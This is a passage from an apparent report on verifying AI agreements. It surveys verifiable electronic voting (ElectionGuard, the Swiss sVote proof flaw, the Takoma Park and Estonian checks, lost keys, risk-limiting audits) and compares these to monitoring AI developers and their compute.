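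Hashes also make it easier for a developer to agree to monitoring. The taps send hashes instead of customers' conversations, and an employee's supervised computer can release a hash to confirm that the declaration on its screen matches the one the verifier holds.

The records may even catch the opening violation later. A site with 20,000 chips can train a forbidden model but can't serve it to hundreds of millions of people. To do that, the developer would have to move the model onto declared chips, which the taps and proofs cover. A government that wanted the model only for its own use could leave it where it was and avoid this check.

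## Verifiable electronic voting: cryptographic checks in real elections

Elections have the longest practical record of cryptographic checks between people who distrust one another. Cryptographers have designed verifiable voting systems since the 1980s, and Dutch voters used one in public elections in 2004 and 2006. The problem resembles AI verification because the election authority has to show that it counted correctly without revealing who voted for whom. Correctly implemented proofs have done this. Problems have come from faulty software, lost keys and too few voters running the checks.

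### Three checks on a ballot

In an end-to-end verifiable election, voters and observers can confirm the result without trusting the election's software, machines or staff. They need to know that:

- the machine encrypted the choice the voter made (cast as intended);
- the published record contains that encrypted ballot unchanged (recorded as cast);
- the announced result is the correct total of the published ballots (tallied as recorded).

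*ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes a free set of tools that Microsoft started in 2018 for all three checks. The first check uses a method now called the Benaloh challenge. After the voter makes a choice, the machine encrypts it and prints a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot. The voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it only after the code is printed. If the voter challenges it, the machine has to open the encryption, and anyone can check that the ballot contains the right choice and matches the printed code. Opening a ballot reveals the vote, so the voter has to discard that ballot and start again.

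As in a random audit, the machine has to commit to each ballot before voters decide which ones to challenge. Suppose it alters 100 votes and voters challenge one ballot in twenty at random. The chance that all the altered ballots go unchallenged is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A machine that altered only 10 votes would go undetected about 60 percent of the time.

Voters have to keep secret whether they will challenge a ballot until the code is printed. Otherwise, the machine could encrypt the ballots due to be challenged correctly and alter any of the others. Benaloh and colleagues report that some users of the tools wanted voters to announce challenges in advance, or to drop challenges altogether.

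A failed challenge can also end in a dispute. If the opened ballot shows a vote for Smith and the voter says they chose Jones, nobody else can tell which is right. One remedy is to print ballots with a code beside every candidate before anyone votes. Anyone can then open an unused ballot and check all of its codes without relying on a voter's word.

For the second check, the authority publishes every encrypted ballot on a public bulletin board, usually an ordinary web page, and voters look up their codes there. The check works only if everyone sees the same list. If the authority signs the list, two different signed versions prove that it cheated. Candidates can also keep their own copies. Before later improvements, an encrypted ballot took up about a megabyte, so a million would have filled about a terabyte. The designers put the ballots in a Merkle tree so that a voter could check one without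 downloading the rest.

ElectionGuard does the third check by adding votes while they are still encrypted. Several officials, called guardians, jointly hold the secret key that matches a public key K. In the basic scheme, a vote v (1 for a candidate, 0 against) becomes a pair of numbers, with a fresh random r for each vote:

(gʳ, Kʳ·gᵛ)

Multiplying the pairs together adds the votes. For votes of 1, 0 and 1, the second number becomes K^R·g², where R is the sum of the three random numbers. The guardians use their key to remove K^R, which leaves g², so the total is 2. They never decrypt an individual cast ballot, and they publish a proof that they decrypted the total correctly. Each ballot also carries a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted values are allowed. Without this proof, a rigged machine could encrypt a vote of 50.

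Addition doesn't suit elections in which voters rank the candidates. These elections can instead pass the encrypted votes through a series of servers that each shuffle and re-encrypt them, so that nobody can trace a vote back to a voter. Each server proves that it output the same votes it received. Officials then decrypt the votes one by one and prove that they did so correctly.

### A passing proof of a false count

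Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal service, offered the cantons an internet voting system called sVote, built by Scytl. From 2016, four cantons used its first version, which was approved for up to half of their voters. A second version, meant for all voters, relied on proofs that votes had been shuffled correctly. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, March 2019) showed that a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

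The fault lay in the commitments inside the proof. To commit to a number a, the server picks a random number r and publishes Hʳ·Gᵃ, where H and G are public numbers. This is binding only if nobody knows the power e that turns H into G. Suppose an insider knows that G = H⁵:

1. The insider commits to 2 using r = 10. The commitment is H¹⁰·G², which equals H²⁰.
2. The insider later claims that the number was 3 and that r was 5. H⁵·G³ also equals H²⁰, so the check passes.

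The Swiss software made these public numbers by raising a fixed base to random exponents. Anyone who kept the exponents could open commitments to different values, and the verifier could not detect it. In an example that Lewis, Pereira and Teague published, the votes going in were for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7, and the votes coming out were for 2, 3, 3 and 7. The winner changed from candidate 2 to candidate 3, and Swiss Post's own code accepted the proof.

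The standard remedy is to derive the public numbers from a hash, so that nobody can choose them to fit a secret they know, and to have every verifier repeat the derivation. Lewis and colleagues found no sign that anyone had planted the fault.

Scytl had a formal proof that the system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and didn't model how the software generated the public numbers. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that the proof's reasoning was wrong, but because its assumption was false, it didn't show that the real system was secure.

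*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes several more faults. In one, the hash that replaced the verifier's random number left out the encrypted vote, a kind of mistake that can also break proofs about AI models. A voter's infected computer could therefore submit a nonsense vote, prove it valid and still show the voter the expected confirmation codes. In another, the proofs from the voter's computer didn't together establish that the vote was well formed, even if each proof was sound.

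Researchers found these faults because Swiss law requires a public review of voting systems above a certain scale and lets anyone examine the source code and publish the results. Two other researchers independently found the fault in the shuffle. The cantons used no version of sVote in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October. New South Wales, Australia, had already used a system with one of the same weaknesses in a state election. Haines and colleagues also found that many other shuffling programs generated their public numbers with no evidence that they did so safely.

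Four cantons have been testing a newer system from Swiss Post. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most advanced in political use, but argue that it still needs machine-checked proofs and protection against corruption of the component that sets up an election.

### How many voters check

One competent outsider running the software is enough to check the proofs of the tally. Only voters can do the first two checks, since nobody else knows what they chose, and few of them do.

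| Election | What voters did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Takoma Park, Maryland, 2009 | 66 voters looked up their codes before the deadline | 3.8% of 1,728 votes |
| Fulton, Wisconsin, 2020 | Voters challenged 4 ballots and cast 398 | 1% of all ballots |
| Estonia, European election, 2024 | Internet voters checked their votes with an app | Nearly 10% |

According to Carback, Chaum and colleagues in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*, Takoma Park held the first government election with both end-to-end verification and secret ballots. Voters marked paper ballots with a special pen, which revealed a three-digit code printed in invisible ink inside each oval they filled. The codes were random, so voters could copy them down and look them up on a website without revealing their votes. To test the printing, an outside auditor exposed every code on about fifty blank ballots and later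 confirmed that each code belonged to the right candidate.

Carback and colleagues write that 66 checks were enough to detect, with high probability, any fraud large enough to change the outcome. A rough calculation supports this for the mayor's race, which the winner took by 1,000 votes to 664. Reversing that result would have required switching at least 169 of the 1,728 votes, and 66 random checks would have had about a one in a thousand chance of missing them all. The council race in Ward 6 ended 138 to 61, so switching 39 votes would have been enough. If the checkers were spread evenly across the city, only about eight lived in the ward, and the chance that all eight would miss the fraud was about one in six, so small contests need a larger share of voters to check.

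One voter complained that the website showed an 8 where he had written down a 0, and said a less trusting person would have taken this as proof of tampering. The system could expose invented complaints, because voters never see the codes for candidates they didn't choose, but it was less help when a voter misread a digit. The team believed the code on the website was right, and later checks by two independent auditors made an error very unlikely.

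Many people in Takoma Park didn't know that they could check, although posters, the ballot and the town newsletter all explained it. Voters' stated intentions are also a poor guide to whether they will check. At a 2022 trial of ElectionGuard in Preston, Idaho, researchers interviewed 109 voters as they left the polls, and almost all said that they would check their codes, according to Center for Civic Design's *Innovation and Elections* (2025).

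A 2023 trial of ElectionGuard in College Park, Maryland, encrypted all 1,468 ballots. In a survey of residents by Center for Civic Design (2024), 49 percent said ElectionGuard had made them more confident, and 36 percent said it had made no difference. Confidence can rise whether or not anyone checks, so the survey is weak evidence of how likely voters were to catch fraud. People who voted by mail couldn't check because they weren't there to collect a code when the scanner read their ballots (ElectionGuard, 2023).

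Estonia has done better, with a much larger system. Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025), the official count, shows 270,818 online votes out of 594,117, or 46 percent. RIA's *I-voting* (2025), from the state agency for information systems, reports that nearly 10 percent of online votes were checked in 2024, a record. If those votes were a random sample, a cheat who altered 100 votes would escape detection about 3 times in 100,000. But voters who check probably differ from those who don't, and malicious software that could predict which voters wouldn't check might alter only their votes.

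### Lost keys

Helios is a free web-based voting system. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used it to elect its rector in 2009, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, has used it for its own elections. In 2025 the IACR voted for a month to fill seven posts and then couldn't read the result. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, all three parts were needed, and one trustee had irretrievably lost his. The association's statement, copied in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, called the loss an honest human mistake. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* and Heise's *WTF* reported that the association had to annul the election and start again.

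Requiring all three parts meant that no two trustees could conspire to read the votes. ElectionGuard allows a smaller quorum. If each trustee had a 2 percent chance of losing a key, an election that needed all three keys would fail about 6 percent of the time, and one that needed any two would fail about 0.1 percent of the time. But with a quorum of two, two dishonest trustees could read individual votes.

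In March 2026, a similar failure left officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-City unable to decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a federal referendum, most of them from citizens living abroad. They tried three USB sticks with the correct code, and none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Basel's authorities blamed their own access to the system, not Swiss Post's software. Prosecutors later announced an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026, Swissinfo reported.

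Neither vote produced a tally, so no proof about one could have saved it. But the keys in these systems protect only ballot secrecy. Benaloh and colleagues point out that even if all of ElectionGuard's guardians conspired with the election administrator, they couldn't fake the evidence for a tally. By contrast, a thief who copied an AI chip's signing key could forge the reports that a verifier relies on.

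Splitting a key also helps only if its holders, called guardians, act independently. In the trials so far, guardians mostly followed the organisers' instructions without question and used the organisers' computers. Benaloh and colleagues say this needs more research.

### Paper records and software independence

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, proposed a test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. It is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. The second Swiss system failed the basic version despite its proofs, because a server could have changed the winner without leaving evidence an auditor could find.

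A correctly built cryptographic system can pass the basic test, but it may show only that something went wrong. Paper ballots let officials recount the votes. Carback's team had earlier built a system that didn't allow a hand count, and thought its next design needed to allow one. In Takoma Park, the hand count was the only audit that officials could finish before certifying the result, because voters could still file complaints about their codes.

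Hand counts of paper ballots can also be wrong. In Fulton, the first hand count differed from ElectionGuard's total by one vote. A recount showed that someone had put a paper ballot in the wrong pile and that the electronic total was right.

A risk-limiting audit checks an electronic count against a sample of paper ballots. It sets a limit, such as 5 percent, on the chance of letting a wrong result stand. Suppose a scanner reports that one candidate beat another by 51,000 votes to 49,000. If the other candidate actually won, the scanner must have misread at least 1,000 of the 100,000 ballots, or 1 percent. An auditor who draws 300 paper ballots at random and compares each with its electronic record would then have less than a 5 percent chance of missing all the misread ballots. If all 300 match, the result stands. If some don't, the auditor draws more ballots and may end up counting them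 all. The sample size depends mainly on the margin, so a landslide requires checking far fewer ballots than a close race.

The most efficient version of this audit publishes the contents of every ballot, which can expose voters to pressure. A vote-buyer could tell someone to fill in the minor races in an unusual pattern and then look for that pattern in the published list. In Inyo County, California, in 2020, officials used ElectionGuard to publish encrypted ballots instead, and decrypted only those in the sample. A pressured voter could then say that their ballot hadn't been sampled.

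Specialists mostly treat cryptography as an addition to paper ballots. ElectionGuard's preferred use is in polling-place ballot scanners, alongside the ordinary count. Benaloh and colleagues don't recommend it for public elections over the internet, partly because verifiability doesn't protect voting servers from a large-scale attack. They made an exception for US House Democrats, who chose their leaders remotely during the pandemic. There were few voters, and they used centrally managed phones and could confirm their votes through a second channel.

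### What the voting proofs leave out

**Eligibility.** A proof that the ballots were tallied correctly would still be valid if a thousand of them came from people who don't exist. ElectionGuard shows how many ballots were counted, but not where they came from. In the United States and many other countries, the list of people who voted is public, so observers can compare its length with the number of ballots and look for invented names. Where the list is secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether insiders added votes.

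**Coercion.** A confirmation code doesn't reveal a vote, so voters can't use it to prove to a buyer how they voted. It doesn't stop a relative from watching someone vote at home, or a hidden camera from recording them in a voting booth. In Helios, only a voter's last ballot counts, so someone who voted under pressure can vote again once the person pressuring them has left.

An infected computer can record a vote before encrypting it, and no later proof will reveal this. It can also try to change the vote. To detect changed votes, the Swiss system posted each voter a sheet of secret codes, one for each possible choice. After voting, the voter checked that the code on the screen matched the code on paper. Voters then had to trust the office that printed the sheets, which knew every code. If that office conspired with whoever controlled the infected computer, the computer could show the voter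 the right code while casting a different vote.

Internet voting combines these problems. According to electoralpractice.ch's *Opinion on the regulation of internet voting* (2025), the election-monitoring arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe acknowledges in an opinion on Estonia's law that internet voting, like other ways of voting, can't fully satisfy every principle of a good election at once. It calls for broad political and public support for how those principles are balanced.

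### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Benaloh challenge is a random audit like those proposed for an AI company's answers. As in the Swiss case, a verifier of AI would have to check how the prover generated a proof system's public numbers, and whether the proven statement implies what the rule requires. A treaty could also adopt the Swiss requirement for public review, because the software that checks the proofs need not contain any secrets, even though the model and the data would stay secret.

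Each voter, however, knows one input to the election, their own choice, and has a reason to complain if the record shows something else. Even 66 voters could make a stolen mayoral election very likely to be discovered. AI verification lacks this outside knowledge, because the developer knows all of a training run's inputs and nobody else knows any. The nearest equivalents are customers, who can keep their own copies of a model's answers, and network taps.

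Votes are also small and countable, so an authority can prove that it tallied every ballot, while a developer can practically prove only a small sample of a large training run. The number of ballots should not exceed the number of people who turned up to vote, which observers at a polling place can count for themselves. A register of AI chips would set a similar limit on training, but a state can keep chips off the register, whereas people who want to vote have to come forward.

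Election fraud has to be large enough to change the result. Reversing a 2 percent margin requires falsifying at least 1 percent of the votes, which gives auditors many false votes to find. By contrast, a single hidden training run is enough to break a limit on AI training.

Finally, states hide more than voters do. A voter wants to keep one choice secret but still wants the authority to count it. A government that breaks a treaty may want to conceal a whole building, its staff and its budget, and it controls the police and courts that a whistleblower would turn to. Even the IACR, with three cooperative trustees and nothing to hide, had to rerun its election. Officials can fix a failed election by rerunning it within a few weeks, but a government can copy the weights of a forbidden model before any inspector arrives.
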